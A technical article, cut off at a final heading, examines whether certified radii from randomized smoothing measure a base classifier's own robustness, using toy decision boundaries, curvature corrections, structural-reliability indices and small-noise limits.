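# Certified radii of smoothed classifiers and the local robustness of their base classifiers

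## The base classifier, the smoothed classifier and their radii

Randomized smoothing builds a classifier whose predictions provably resist small changes to the input. It runs an existing model, the base classifier, on many copies of an input, each with different random noise. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier gives most often on those copies. The certified radius is the distance within which the smoothed classifier's label provably stays the same, and it grows with the size of the majority. The method needs only the base classifier's outputs, so it suits models of any architecture. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, use it as their reference certificate and report that it takes around 2,000 runs of the model per input.

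The certified radius is a guarantee about the smoothed classifier. People may be tempted to use it to measure the base classifier's robustness at the same input as well, because the base classifier is often the model they deploy or attack, and its robustness is very hard to compute. Whether this use is justified depends on four distances that the literature does not always distinguish.

### The base classifier and its radius

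A classifier maps an input, such as an image stored as a list of pixel values, to one of a fixed set of labels. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes adversarial examples as inputs whose classification an attacker can change, often with a minimal perturbation. A person still recognises the original class of a perturbed image and may not notice the change.

Certificates from Gaussian noise measure the size of a change by its Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a perturbation of length 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 (its full range), 100 pixels by 25 each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each.

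Write f for the base classifier and x for an input. The base radius d is the distance from x to the nearest point where f changes its label:

d(x) = inf { ‖δ‖₂ : f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) }

Here δ is the perturbation, ‖δ‖₂ is its Euclidean length, and inf is the greatest lower bound of the lengths that change the label. The error set consists of the points where f gives a different label from the one it gives x, so d is the distance from x to the error set. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) define the same quantity for a general choice of distance, call it the input space margin, and note that computing it exactly is intractable for deep networks. An attack that finds a label-changing point proves only that d is no larger than the distance to that point, since a closer one may exist. Exact verification would determine whether one does, but in 2019 Cohen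 and colleagues knew of no exact method that had scaled past networks of about 100,000 activations.

"Error" here means a change of label, not a mistake. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that a certificate bounds the distance from x to the nearest input with a different label, and that the label at x may itself be wrong. A misclassified image can therefore have a large radius, as can an image that an attacker has already altered.

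### The smoothed classifier and the certificate

Gaussian noise adds to each coordinate of x an independent random number from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give the noisy input:

g(x) = the label c that maximises P( f(x + ε) = c ), with ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The top-class probability pA is the probability of that winning label, and pB is the probability of the runner-up. The vote gives no special weight to f's label for the clean input, so g(x) and f(x) can differ.

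The true smoothed radius is the distance from x to the nearest point where g changes its label. It is the definition of d with g in place of f, and for a neural network it is no easier to compute. What Cohen and colleagues proved is a lower bound on it, the certified radius:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, maps a probability to the corresponding z. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.841) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The value grows without limit as the probability approaches 1.

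With two classes pB equals 1 − pA, and because the bell curve is symmetric, Φ⁻¹(1 − pA) equals −Φ⁻¹(pA). The formula then shortens to

R = σΦ⁻¹(pA)

At σ = 0.25 and pA = 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.326, or about 0.58. No perturbation shorter than that can change the smoothed label. For instance, altering a single pixel by less than about 148 steps out of 255 leaves the label the same.

The short form remains valid with more than two classes, but it can give a smaller radius. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) compares the two forms: since pB is at most 1 − pA, the short form never exceeds the full one. At σ = 0.25, with pA = 0.60 and pB = 0.10, the full form certifies a radius of 0.19 and the short form 0.06. The full form can also certify a radius when pA is at or below one half, which the short form cannot do.

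The proof for two classes shows where the formula comes from. Among all base classifiers that return the top label with probability pA around x, the one that returns it least often around x + δ is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the shift δ. For that classifier, the probability of the top label after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). Every other base classifier with the same pA returns the top label at least as often after the shift, so g keeps its label throughout the ball of that radius. The argument holds regardless of how f works or was trained. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the bound is tight in the sense that, for any shift longer than R, some base classifier with the same pA and pB produces a different smoothed label. So no larger radius can follow from those two probabilities alone,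 though a given f may be much better than the worst case.

The theorem guarantees that R never exceeds the true smoothed radius, but not that R is close to it. Zargarbashi and colleagues call such certificates sound but not complete, meaning that a failure to certify an input does not show that the input is vulnerable.

In practice pA is unknown, so Cohen and colleagues run f on a finite number of noisy copies, compute a lower confidence bound on pA from the votes, and put that bound into the short formula. The result is the estimated certified radius. With their usual settings, they use 100,000 copies, and the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which g is not robust. The estimated certified radius is therefore at most R with high probability, and R is always at most the true smoothed radius.

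### Where the base radius stands

The base radius has no fixed place in that ordering, as three toy classifiers on a line show. Each gives the input 0 the label A, and the noise level is 1 in all three cases.

| Where f does not return A | Base radius d | pA | True smoothed radius | Certified radius R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 1 | 1 |
| Above 1 and below −1 | 1 | 0.683 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
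| Only between 0.10 and 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.996 | Infinite | 2.65 |

With a single threshold, all three radii agree. Cohen and colleagues showed more generally that if f is a two-class linear classifier, g is identical to f and R equals the distance to the boundary. Errors on both sides lower pA without bringing the nearest error any closer, so R falls to less than half the base radius. The sliver's near edge is only 0.10 away, but noise lands in the sliver about four times in a thousand, so R is more than 26 times the base radius. This is consistent with the theorem, because the sliver's class is never the most probable under noise at any point on the line, and so g's label never changes.

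Cohen and colleagues made clear that they were certifying the smoothed classifier. Earlier researchers had hypothesised that a network's robustness to random noise is linked to its robustness to adversarial perturbations. Cohen and colleagues present smoothing as a way to use f's robustness to noise to make a new classifier that is robust to adversarial perturbations. Smoothing does not require the two kinds of robustness to be linked in f, so its success is not evidence that they are.

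### Equal radii and equal order

Even without a general inequality between R and d, R might track d on the inputs and models that matter in practice. R might be roughly equal to d, in which case the certified radius would be a good estimate of the base radius. Or R might only preserve rank, meaning that of any two inputs, the one with the larger base radius also has the larger certified radius.

Approximating d and ranking inputs in the same order as d are separate properties. If R were half of d at every input, the ranking would be perfect but every value would be wrong. If R is instead within some error e of d at every input, two inputs whose base radii differ by more than 2e keep their order, but inputs with closer radii can swap.

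Many purposes require only that inputs be ranked correctly by base radius. Ngnawé and colleagues studied the same question for a different stand-in for the base radius, the logit margin, which is the gap between a network's two highest raw scores. They proved that a cut-off on the logit margin can perfectly separate robust from non-robust inputs at every robustness threshold if and only if the margin orders inputs as the base radius does. Their argument does not depend on any special property of logits, so it also applies to R. Cullen and colleagues also allow that certificates might be used to "stack-rank risk", but they are discussing whether attacked inputs receive smaller certificates than clean ones, a pattern they describe as a heuristic with "no theoretical backing".

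Φ⁻¹ is an increasing function, so at a fixed noise level the short form of R, σΦ⁻¹(pA), ranks inputs in the same order as pA. At σ = 0.25, raising pA from 0.90 to 0.99 and then to 0.999 raises R from 0.32 to 0.58 and then to 0.77. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) builds a faster certification method on the fact that R increases with pA. When g and f agree on the clean input, 1 − pA is the probability that noise lands in the error set. Rank preservation then depends on whether inputs whose nearest error is farther away also have less of the error set within reach of the noise. The base radius depends on a single nearest point, whereas pA depends on how much of the surrounding space the errors fill.

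In the full formula, the radius depends on the runner-up's probability pB as well as on pA, so ranking inputs by pA can differ from ranking them by radius. At σ = 0.25, an input with pA = 0.60 and pB = 0.10 has a radius of 0.19, while one with pA = 0.55 and pB = 0.05 has a larger radius of 0.22 despite its smaller pA.

Real models will rarely preserve every pair, and Kendall's tau measures how nearly they do. It takes all pairs of inputs, counts those that the two measures order alike (concordant pairs) and those that they order oppositely (discordant pairs), and divides the difference by the total number of pairs. Take four inputs at σ = 0.25:

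| Input | Base radius d | pA | Certified radius R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.58 |

Four inputs make six pairs. Five are concordant, and inputs 2 and 3 form the one discordant pair, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A value of 1 means identical rankings, −1 means exactly reversed ones, and unrelated measures give values near 0. Ngnawé and colleagues found rank correlations of up to 0.86 between the logit margins of adversarially trained image classifiers and their base radii, estimated by attack. Without ties, a correlation of 0.86 means that the two measures order about 93% of pairs the same way.

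### The claim under test

Qu, Li and Wang (2023), in *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models*, assert a version of both properties. Segmentation models label every pixel of an image, and Qu and colleagues use certified radii to choose which pixels to concentrate an attack on. The attack targets the base model, but the radii come from a smoothed version of it, so the method needs a claim that connects the two models, which the paper gives in Remark 3.

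Qu and colleagues remark that if image A is intrinsically more robust than image B on the base model, adding a small noise to both leaves A more robust than B on the smoothed model. They also remark that when σ is small, the smoothed model's certified radius is close to the base model's, which is hard to compute. They therefore conclude that the radius computed for a pixel after smoothing also shows how robust the base model is at that pixel.

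They give this as their reason for using randomized smoothing but prove neither part. The order of the pixels' radii matters more to them than the size. In Remark 1 they say they rely on this order to identify relative vulnerability, and they concede that their formula may not be tight for segmentation.

Qu and colleagues' use of the term "certified radius" obscures a step in their argument. They define it, for both base and smoothed models, as the largest perturbation size that the model withstands. This is essentially the base radius for the base model and the true smoothed radius for the smoothed model. But they then compute R, which is σΦ⁻¹ of the highest smoothed score and only a lower bound on the true smoothed radius. Their conclusion therefore requires the order to be preserved both from the base radius to the true smoothed radius and from the true smoothed radius to R. Remark 3 covers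 only the first step.

They also use soft smoothing, which averages the base model's confidence scores over the noise, whereas Cohen and colleagues count labels (hard-label smoothing). The choice can change a radius greatly. If the base model gives the same label a confidence of 0.6, its highest score, on every noisy copy, that label wins every vote, so its hard-label pA is 1 and R is infinite. The soft average is 0.6, which gives a radius of 0.06 at σ = 0.25.

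## How the shape of the decision boundary affects the certified radius

How the certified radius compares with the base radius depends on the shape of the decision boundary, the surface where f changes its label. Suppose g and f give x the same label, so that 1 − pA is the probability of the error set, and let R have its short form, R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

### Flat boundaries

A two-class linear classifier computes w·x + b, a weighted sum of the input's coordinates plus a constant, and chooses the label by the sign of the result. Its decision boundary is flat. It is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in more. The base radius is the perpendicular distance from x to that boundary, |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂.

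Noise that runs parallel to a flat boundary cannot change the label, so only the perpendicular part matters. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, which makes the perpendicular part a single normal number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A noisy copy keeps its label unless that number carries it more than d toward the boundary. Hence

pA = Φ(d/σ)

This exceeds one half whenever d is positive, so g returns the same label as f at every input off the boundary. The certified radius follows by substitution:

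R = σΦ⁻¹(Φ(d/σ)) = d

For a linear classifier, the noise level σ cancels, so the certified radius equals the distance to the decision boundary at every σ and in any number of dimensions, as Cohen and colleagues showed. Ranking inputs by certified radius therefore gives the same order as ranking them by their distance to the boundary.

The same relation is familiar from work on noise robustness, in a different notation. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, write μ for the error rate under noise, which is 1 − pA here, and give the distance to the nearest error of a linear model as

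d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

In an example from Ford and colleagues, a linear model that errs on 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1 has its nearest error at distance 0.23. This distance does not depend on the number of dimensions, n, but a typical noisy copy lies σ√n from the input, so 0.23 seems nearer as n grows. In three dimensions, the typical noisy copy is about 0.17 away. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images with 3,072 values each, it is about 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error. An error rate that looks small therefore goes with a small base radius. Using the same formula, Ford and colleagues calculate that even at σ = 0.6 the error rate must fall below 10⁻¹⁵ before the nearest error is more than 5.0 away. They also found that the linear formula approximately held for most test images in trained networks.

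The exact match between the certified radius and the distance to the decision boundary requires two classes as well as a linear classifier. With more than two classes, a linear classifier computes one weighted sum per label and returns the label with the largest sum. The region for one label can then have several flat boundaries, and noise can move an input across any of them, not only the nearest.

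### Convex regions

A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. Every point on the edge of a convex set lies on a hyperplane that has the whole set on one side. That side is called a supporting half-space. Half-spaces are useful here because their probability under the noise has an exact formula. If x is inside a half-space, at distance t from its edge, then x plus noise stays inside with probability Φ(t/σ).

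Suppose first that the correct region, the set of points where f returns the label it gives x, is convex. Let z be the point on its edge nearest to x, at distance d. A supporting half-space at z contains the correct region, and its edge passes through z, so that edge is at most d from x. A noisy copy of x lands in the correct region at most as often as it lands in the half-space. So pA is at most Φ(d/σ), and R is at most d.

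Now suppose the error set is convex. Let z be the error point nearest x, at distance d, and draw the hyperplane through z perpendicular to the line from x to z. No error point lies on the near side of this hyperplane. If one did, the segment from z to that point would also consist of errors, and points on it near z would be closer to x than z is. The noisy input therefore lands in the error set with probability at most Φ(−d/σ), the probability that it crosses the hyperplane. So pA is at least Φ(d/σ), and R is at least d.

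Both results hold at every noise level, but neither gives the size of the gap between R and d, and a neural network's regions need not be convex in either sense. For a decision boundary of any shape, R is smaller than d exactly when noise is more likely to land on errors in front of the hyperplane at the nearest error than on correctly labelled points behind it. This is because the error probability equals the probability of crossing the hyperplane, plus the probability of landing on an error in front of it, minus the probability of landing on a correctly labelled point behind it.

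The upper bound for convex correct regions depends on the short form of R. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance 0.45, σ = 0.25, and ten other labels equally share the noise that falls beyond the boundary. The short form gives 0.45, but the full form gives 0.56 because each runner-up label has a probability of only 0.0036. The larger value is valid for g, since no single rival label gains a majority just beyond the boundary, but it overstates the base radius of 0.45.

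### Walls, corners and strips

An input can have a larger base radius than another input and still have a smaller certified radius. For example, suppose σ = 0.25 and the base classifier is correct inside a slab and wrong on either side of it. An input x midway between the slab's two boundaries is 0.5, or two standard deviations, from each. Noise crosses one or the other 4.6% of the time, so pA = 0.954 and R = 0.42. A second input, 0.45 from a single flat boundary, has R = 0.45.

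Both cases can occur in one classifier. On a line, let f return A between −0.5 and 0.5 and again from 10 upward, and B everywhere else. The input 0 is in the slab, 0.5 from the boundary, and the input 10.45 is 0.45 from the single wall. If the two sides of the slab had different labels, the full form would give the slab input a radius of 0.46, and the input farther from the boundary would again have the larger radius. However, an input 0.47 from a single wall would still have a larger radius than the slab input, despite being closer to the boundary.

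Within one slab, the certified radius R ranks inputs in the same order as d, the distance to the nearest wall. Cohen and colleagues prove that an interval of fixed width contains the most noise when it is centred at x, so moving x from the centre toward a wall lowers both d and pA, and R falls with pA. R and d also get closer in size near a wall. For an input 0.3 from one wall and 0.7 from the other, d is 0.3 and R is 0.297. The two rankings differ for pairs of inputs when the decision boundary has a different shape around each input.

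In higher dimensions, we can add more pairs of walls, each pair perpendicular to all the others and each wall 0.5 from x. The components of Gaussian noise in perpendicular directions are independent, so with k pairs in total, the probability of staying between all the walls is 0.954^k.

| Pairs of walls | Base radius d | pA | Certified radius R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.954 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.911 | 0.34 |
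| 5 | 0.5 | 0.792 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.628 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 0.497 | None |

With ten pairs of walls, any input with only a single wall, more than about 0.08 away, gets a larger certified radius than x. With fifteen pairs, the correct label no longer has a majority. If f's errors all have the same label, g returns that label at x, even though f makes no error within 0.5 of x. Fifteen pairs take up only 15 of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

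Rounding off the corners of the correct region further lowers the probability that the noisy input stays inside it. If the region is a ball of radius 0.5 around x, this probability is 0.865 in two dimensions, 0.594 in four, and 0.451 in five, which is below one half.

Thin error regions can instead make R much larger than d, the distance from x to the nearest error. In two dimensions, suppose the errors fill an infinite strip that starts 0.1 from x and runs straight away from it, with a half-width of 0.001σ. The strip is convex, so R must be at least 0.1. Noise lands in the strip about 2.8 times in 10,000, which gives an R of about 0.86. This input therefore has a larger R than one whose errors begin at a flat boundary 0.8 away, even though its nearest error is eight times closer. A thinner strip would raise R further and leave d at 0.1.

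### Two indices in structural engineering

Engineers used the same pair of quantities decades before randomized smoothing. A structure has uncertain loads and strengths, and some combinations of them make it fail. Engineers transform these variables to have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and no correlation, which puts the expected state of the structure at the origin. A surface separates the safe states from the failures. *Exact and Invariant Second-Moment Code Format* (1974), by Hasofer and Lind, introduced the geometric reliability index, a measure of safety equal to the distance from the origin to this surface. It does not change when the failure condition is rewritten in an equivalent form. For a smoothed classifier, with x at the origin and distances in units of σ, the index is d/σ.

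Ditlevsen and Madsen (2005), in *Structural Reliability Methods*, explain that the distance did not satisfy engineers because it assigns the same safety to all surfaces with the same nearest point, however differently they curve away from it. Engineers want a structure to count as safer than another if its safe set strictly contains the other's, but the two distances are often equal. Ditlevsen and Madsen therefore require an index that respects this ordering, agrees with the distance for flat surfaces and treats all directions alike. They add further conditions of simplicity, including a product rule for separate coordinates, and the only index that meets them all is Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the normal probability of the safe set. This is the generalized reliability index, which Ditlevsen proposed in 1979. For a base classifier, p is pA, so the index equals R/σ.

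R therefore matches d if and only if the two reliability indices agree. Engineers care about the total probability of failure and use the distance to approximate it, because loads are not chosen to hit a structure's weakest point. An attacker needs only one error, so for robustness to attack the distance is the right quantity and the probability is a proxy for it.

Ditlevsen and Madsen also give a counterpart to the many walls, in which a structure of random strength must survive a series of random loads and each load adds one more way to fail. The distance index stays at 5 however many loads there are, but the probability index falls from 5 with one load to about 4.5 with ten and 2.9 with ten thousand. They note that the distance index is an upper limit on the probability index here because the safe set is convex. This is the first of the two convexity results, stated in their terms.

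### Curvature corrections

Engineers approximate the failure probability in two stages, both of which apply to classifiers. The first-order reliability method replaces the boundary with its tangent hyperplane at the nearest failure point. For a classifier, the error probability becomes Φ(−d/σ), which amounts to setting R equal to d. The second-order method also uses the boundary's curvature at that point. Breitung's *Asymptotic Approximations for Multinormal Integrals* (1984) showed that the linear approximation can have large relative errors, whereas a quadratic one gives the correct limiting behaviour. *Computing Rare Probabilities of Voltage Collapse* (2026) gives the same first-order formula for Gaussian uncertainty in power grids, and a second-order formula with the same curvature factor.

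In n dimensions a smooth boundary has n − 1 principal curvatures at each point, one for each of n − 1 perpendicular directions along the surface. Each curvature kᵢ is the inverse of the radius of the circle that best fits the boundary in that direction. Count it as positive where the boundary bends toward x, as the inside of a ball does, and as negative where it bends away. Breitung's formula, with distances in the units of the input, is

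1 − pA ≈ Φ(−d/σ) × ∏ (1 − d·kᵢ)^(−1/2)

where ∏ multiplies the factors for all n − 1 directions. The approximation becomes exact in relative terms as d/σ grows, but Ditlevsen and Madsen warn that its error at any finite value is unknown. They convert the result to the probability index, which in terms of radii reads

R² ≈ d² + σ² Σ ln(1 − d·kᵢ)

If every product d·kᵢ is small and the total correction is small too, this simplifies to

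R ≈ d − (σ²/2) Σ kᵢ

Noise moves a copy of x along the tangent hyperplane as well as toward the boundary. After a move of length s along the hyperplane in direction i, the boundary has bent toward x by about kᵢs²/2. The average of s² is σ², so each direction brings the boundary nearer by σ²kᵢ/2 on average.

The gap between R and d depends on the sum of the boundary's curvatures over all directions, which can be large in high dimensions even when each curvature is tiny. For a 3,072-dimensional input with d = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, if the correct region is a ball of radius 1,000, each of the 3,071 curvatures is 0.001 and R is about 0.40. If the ball has a radius of 200, R is about 0.02. Within 0.5 of the nearest error, the smaller ball departs from its tangent hyperplane by only about 0.0006, so a plot at that scale would show a straight line. But a typical noisy copy lies 13.9 from x, and by that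 distance the ball has curved in by about 0.48. R matches d only if the boundary stays nearly flat out to the typical length of the noise.

Under the short formula, an input with a larger base radius d also has the larger R only if its lead in d exceeds σ²/2 times its excess in summed curvature. At σ = 0.25, a summed curvature 3.2 higher cancels a lead of 0.1, which is about 0.001 per direction for a CIFAR-10 image. Only differences in summed curvature between inputs can change the ranking, because even strong curvature shifts every R by the same amount if its sum is the same for all inputs.

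Ditlevsen and Madsen call a surface "almost plane" if the distance index is within about 5% of the probability index. For d = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, this requires the summed curvature to stay below 0.8. If the curvature is spread evenly over the directions of a CIFAR-10 image, that limit corresponds to a radius of curvature of nearly 4,000 in each direction. Ditlevsen and Madsen report that surfaces in realistic structures are often almost plane, and that where curvature does matter it usually involves only a few of the variables, but neither is guaranteed for a network with thousands of inputs.

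Curvature at the nearest error also cannot be used to detect errors elsewhere. Both walls of the slab are flat, so the correction is zero and the formula gives an R of 0.5 instead of 0.42. When there are several walls, Ditlevsen and Madsen use a tangent hyperplane at each locally nearest point. The total error probability is then at least the probability of crossing the most likely wall and at most the sum of the probabilities for all walls. For the slab, the sum is exact because noise cannot cross both walls at once. For ten pairs of walls, the sum guarantees only that R is at least 0.03, while the true value is 0.08. Applying these bounds to a network requires finding all the nearby walls, which is harder than finding the nearest one.

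### Distances along random directions

In machine learning, *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) studied curvature by comparing d with the distance one must travel from x in a random direction before the label changes. It did not study pA. For a flat boundary, this distance is about √n times d, because a random direction in high dimensions is almost parallel to the boundary and only about 1/√n of each step leads toward it.

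Fawzi and colleagues also studied a mixture of random and adversarial change, the shortest label-changing perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace. For a flat boundary, its length is about √(n/m) times d. They proved that the same formula holds for curved boundaries, within constant factors, if the curvature times d is below a small multiple of m/n. They measure curvature as the inverse radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side, taken at the worst point of the whole boundary between two classes. The condition contains a factor of n because slight bending in every direction adds up, which is also why the engineers' correction contains a sum.

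The theorem gives only a weak guarantee about ranking for a single random direction. At a typical confidence parameter (δ = 0.05), the bounds for a two-class linear model run from 0.31 to 33 times √n·d. Two inputs would need base radii more than 100 times apart for these bounds alone to determine their order. For a curved boundary and inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, the theorem also requires a radius of curvature more than 16 million times the base radius. Much of this looseness comes from choosing one direction at random. The certified radius combines all directions, and for a flat boundary the looseness vanishes.

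Fawzi and colleagues measured the ratio of the subspace distance to √(n/m)·d on 1,000 images for each of four networks. The ratio should be close to 1 for a flat boundary. With subspaces of one hundredth of the full dimension, it averaged 1.04 for each of two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.08. For a small network on CIFAR-10, it averaged 1.10, with a standard deviation of 0.19. The boundaries also looked nearly straight in two-dimensional slices, except where the boundaries of different classes meet.

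This is good evidence that the boundaries are fairly flat out to about ten times the base radius, which is the length of the perturbations in those subspaces. Smoothing noise reaches farther. With d = 0.5 and σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, a typical noisy copy is 28 base radii away, and for larger images the multiple grows with √n. Junctions also matter, because noisy copies assigned to a second wrong class beyond a junction count toward 1 − pA, just as those beyond a second wall do.

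### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

One result relates error rates to distances with no assumption about shape. The classical isoperimetric inequality states that among all plane figures of a given area, the disc has the shortest perimeter. Its Gaussian version concerns probability instead of area. Among all sets that noise hits with a given probability, half-spaces gain the least probability when one enlarges them to include every point within some distance t. For an error set E that noise around x hits with probability μ,

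P( x + ε lies within t of E ) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ )

Ford and colleagues apply this inequality to classifiers. If μ is below one half, setting t = −σΦ⁻¹(μ) makes the right-hand side exactly one half, so at least half of all noisy copies lie within t of an error. Since μ = 1 − pA, this t is the certified radius R. For any f, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is therefore at most R.

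The clean input x can be farther than R from the nearest error. For the slab, R = 0.42 and the nearest error is 0.5 away. The inequality concerns the proportion of noisy copies near an error, and x is a single point that doesn't affect that proportion. In high dimensions x is also unlike its copies, since nearly all of them lie about σ√n away from it. As a result, x can be much farther from an error than many of its copies are. The input with ten pairs of walls is 0.5 from the nearest error, while half of its noisy copies are within 0.04 of one.

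Ford and colleagues describe half-spaces as the most robust error sets for a given error rate. This is true of the distance from the median noisy copy to the nearest error, but not of the distance from the clean input. At the same error rate, the nearest error is farther from the clean input when the errors lie outside a slab than when they lie beyond a single wall, and it is farther still when they lie outside a ball.

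For a given pA, the base radius d is largest when the correct region is a ball centered on x. The correct region always contains the open ball of radius d around x, so the probability that noise stays inside that ball is at most pA. At CIFAR-10 size, with σ = 0.25 and pA = 0.99, this limits d to about 14.3. However, errors can lie arbitrarily close to x in a region so thin that noise almost never lands there. Without some restriction on the shape of the correct region, the certified radius in this example, 0.58, is therefore compatible with any base radius from just above 0 to about 14.3.

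## What happens as the noise shrinks to zero

At a fixed noise level, the same certified radius can correspond to a huge range of base radii. That range narrows to nothing as σ shrinks with the classifier held fixed, because almost all of the remaining error probability comes from the errors nearest to x. In the second half of Remark 3, Qu and colleagues rely on small noise to bring the two models' certified radii close together. Their argument works for hard-label smoothing with exact probabilities, but they use soft smoothing, for which the computed radius shrinks to zero.

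Both kinds of smoothing are common. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) states Cohen and colleagues' theorem for a classifier that counts labels, while *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) uses one that averages a network's output probabilities.

### The limit for hard labels

Let μ = 1 − pA again be the error probability. Rearranging the short form of R gives μ = Φ(−R/σ). The proof bounds μ above and below, then converts these bounds into a statement about R.

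The upper bound uses only the length of the noise. No error is closer to x than d, so noise shorter than d cannot cause one:

μ ≤ P( ‖ε‖₂ ≥ d )

For the lower bound, choose any small distance η and suppose that some ball of errors, with volume V, lies entirely within d + η of x. The noise density is lowest at the points farthest from x, so throughout the ball it is at least its value at distance d + η. Multiplying by the volume gives

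μ ≥ V (2πσ²)^(−n/2) exp( −(d + η)² / 2σ² )

As σ shrinks, the exponential factor dominates everything else. Take the logarithm of each bound and multiply by σ². The terms that involve V, the number of dimensions n and powers of σ all vanish in the limit. The upper bound tends to −d²/2 and the lower bound to −(d + η)²/2. Since η can be as small as we like,

σ² ln μ → −d²/2

The last step needs the standard approximation for the tail of a bell curve, which Dematteis, Grafke and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Extreme event quantification in dynamical systems with random components*, derive for a flat boundary:

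Φ(−t) ≈ exp(−t²/2) / (t√(2π))

The approximation is about 4% too high at t = 5, and its relative error vanishes as t grows. Substituting t = R/σ shows that σ² ln μ also approaches −R²/2, so R tends to d. We don't need to assume separately that g agrees with f at x, because pA tends to 1 as σ shrinks whenever d is positive.

This is a case of the large-deviation principle, also known as the Laplace principle, which describes how fast the probability of a rare event falls as the noise shrinks. *Large deviations of Schramm-Loewner evolutions* (2021) states it in general form. A rate function assigns a value to each point, and the logarithm of the probability depends, to leading order, only on the lowest value in the set. For Gaussian noise, the rate function is half the squared distance from x. *Computing Rare Probabilities of Voltage Collapse* notes that the square root of twice the lowest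 value, in units of σ, is the engineers' distance index.

### The nearest error must have volume

The lower bound fails if the nearest error is an isolated point, because Gaussian noise hits a single point with probability zero. It fails for the same reason if the nearest errors form only a curve in two dimensions or a surface in three. In these cases R tends to the distance at which errors first fill some volume, which can be much larger than d. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023) point out in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* that when an attack finds an adversarial example, it remains unclear whether the example is isolated or belongs to a large set.

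Most neural networks satisfy the condition anyway, because they compute a score for each label and the scores usually vary continuously with the input. If another label's score is strictly higher at some point, it stays higher throughout a small ball around that point, so only errors that depend on exact ties can have zero volume.

When the error region is thin, the certified radius still converges to the distance to the nearest error, but σ must be smaller before it gets close. For the sliver of errors between 0.10 and 0.11 on a line, the certified radius falls from 2.65 at σ = 1 to 0.20 at σ = 0.1, 0.103 at σ = 0.03 and 0.100 at σ = 0.01. Dematteis and colleagues warn that their version of the theorem can fail if the region gets thinner as the event becomes rarer. That cannot happen here, because the error set of a fixed classifier does not change with σ, so the sliver's width in units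 of σ grows as σ shrinks.

### The slab at smaller noise levels

At σ = 0.25, the input midway between two walls had a smaller certified radius than an input 0.45 from a single flat wall, even though its nearest error was farther away, at 0.5. At σ = 0.1, each of the two walls is five standard deviations away, and noise crosses one of them about six times in ten million. The certified radius is then 0.49 for the input between two walls and 0.45 for the other, so the input farther from its nearest error has the larger radius. The order switches just below σ = 0.2.

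Adding perpendicular pairs of walls, each wall 0.5 from x, shows how much the required σ depends on the shape of the error set. The last column has a pair of walls for every dimension of a CIFAR-10 image, so the correct region is a cube.

| σ | R, 1 pair | R, 15 pairs | R, 3,072 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.423 | None | None |
| 0.10 | 0.486 | 0.430 | 0.292 |
| 0.05 | 0.497 | 0.483 | 0.455 |
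| 0.02 | 0.499 | 0.497 | 0.493 |

At σ = 0.1, the input with fifteen pairs still ranks below the input with the single wall at 0.45. By σ = 0.05, even the cube ranks slightly above the single-wall input.

A sharper version of the limit explains the speed of this convergence. Schorlepp, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Methods for Computing Sharp Extreme Event Probabilities in Infinite-Dimensional Stochastic Systems*, describe the Laplace method as taking the probability of the most likely way for the event to happen and multiplying it by a factor for the neighbourhood. For a smooth boundary with a single nearest error, the error probability approaches C·Φ(−d/σ), where C is the curvature factor from Breitung's formula. With several equally near errors, the contributions add up, so the slab has C = 2. Converting to radii gives

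R ≈ d − σ² ln(C)/d

The gap between R and d therefore shrinks with the square of σ. For the slab at σ = 0.1, this formula gives 0.486, which matches the exact value to three decimals.

It follows from this limit that if two inputs have different base radii, their certified radii are in the correct order at every sufficiently small σ. For any finite set of inputs with distinct base radii, some σ is small enough for all pairs, and Kendall's tau then equals 1. Pairs with close base radii need smaller noise. If the single wall were 0.495 away instead of 0.45, the slab input would have the larger certified radius only below about σ = 0.06. There may be no single σ that works for every input a classifier might receive.

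### How small the noise must be in high dimensions

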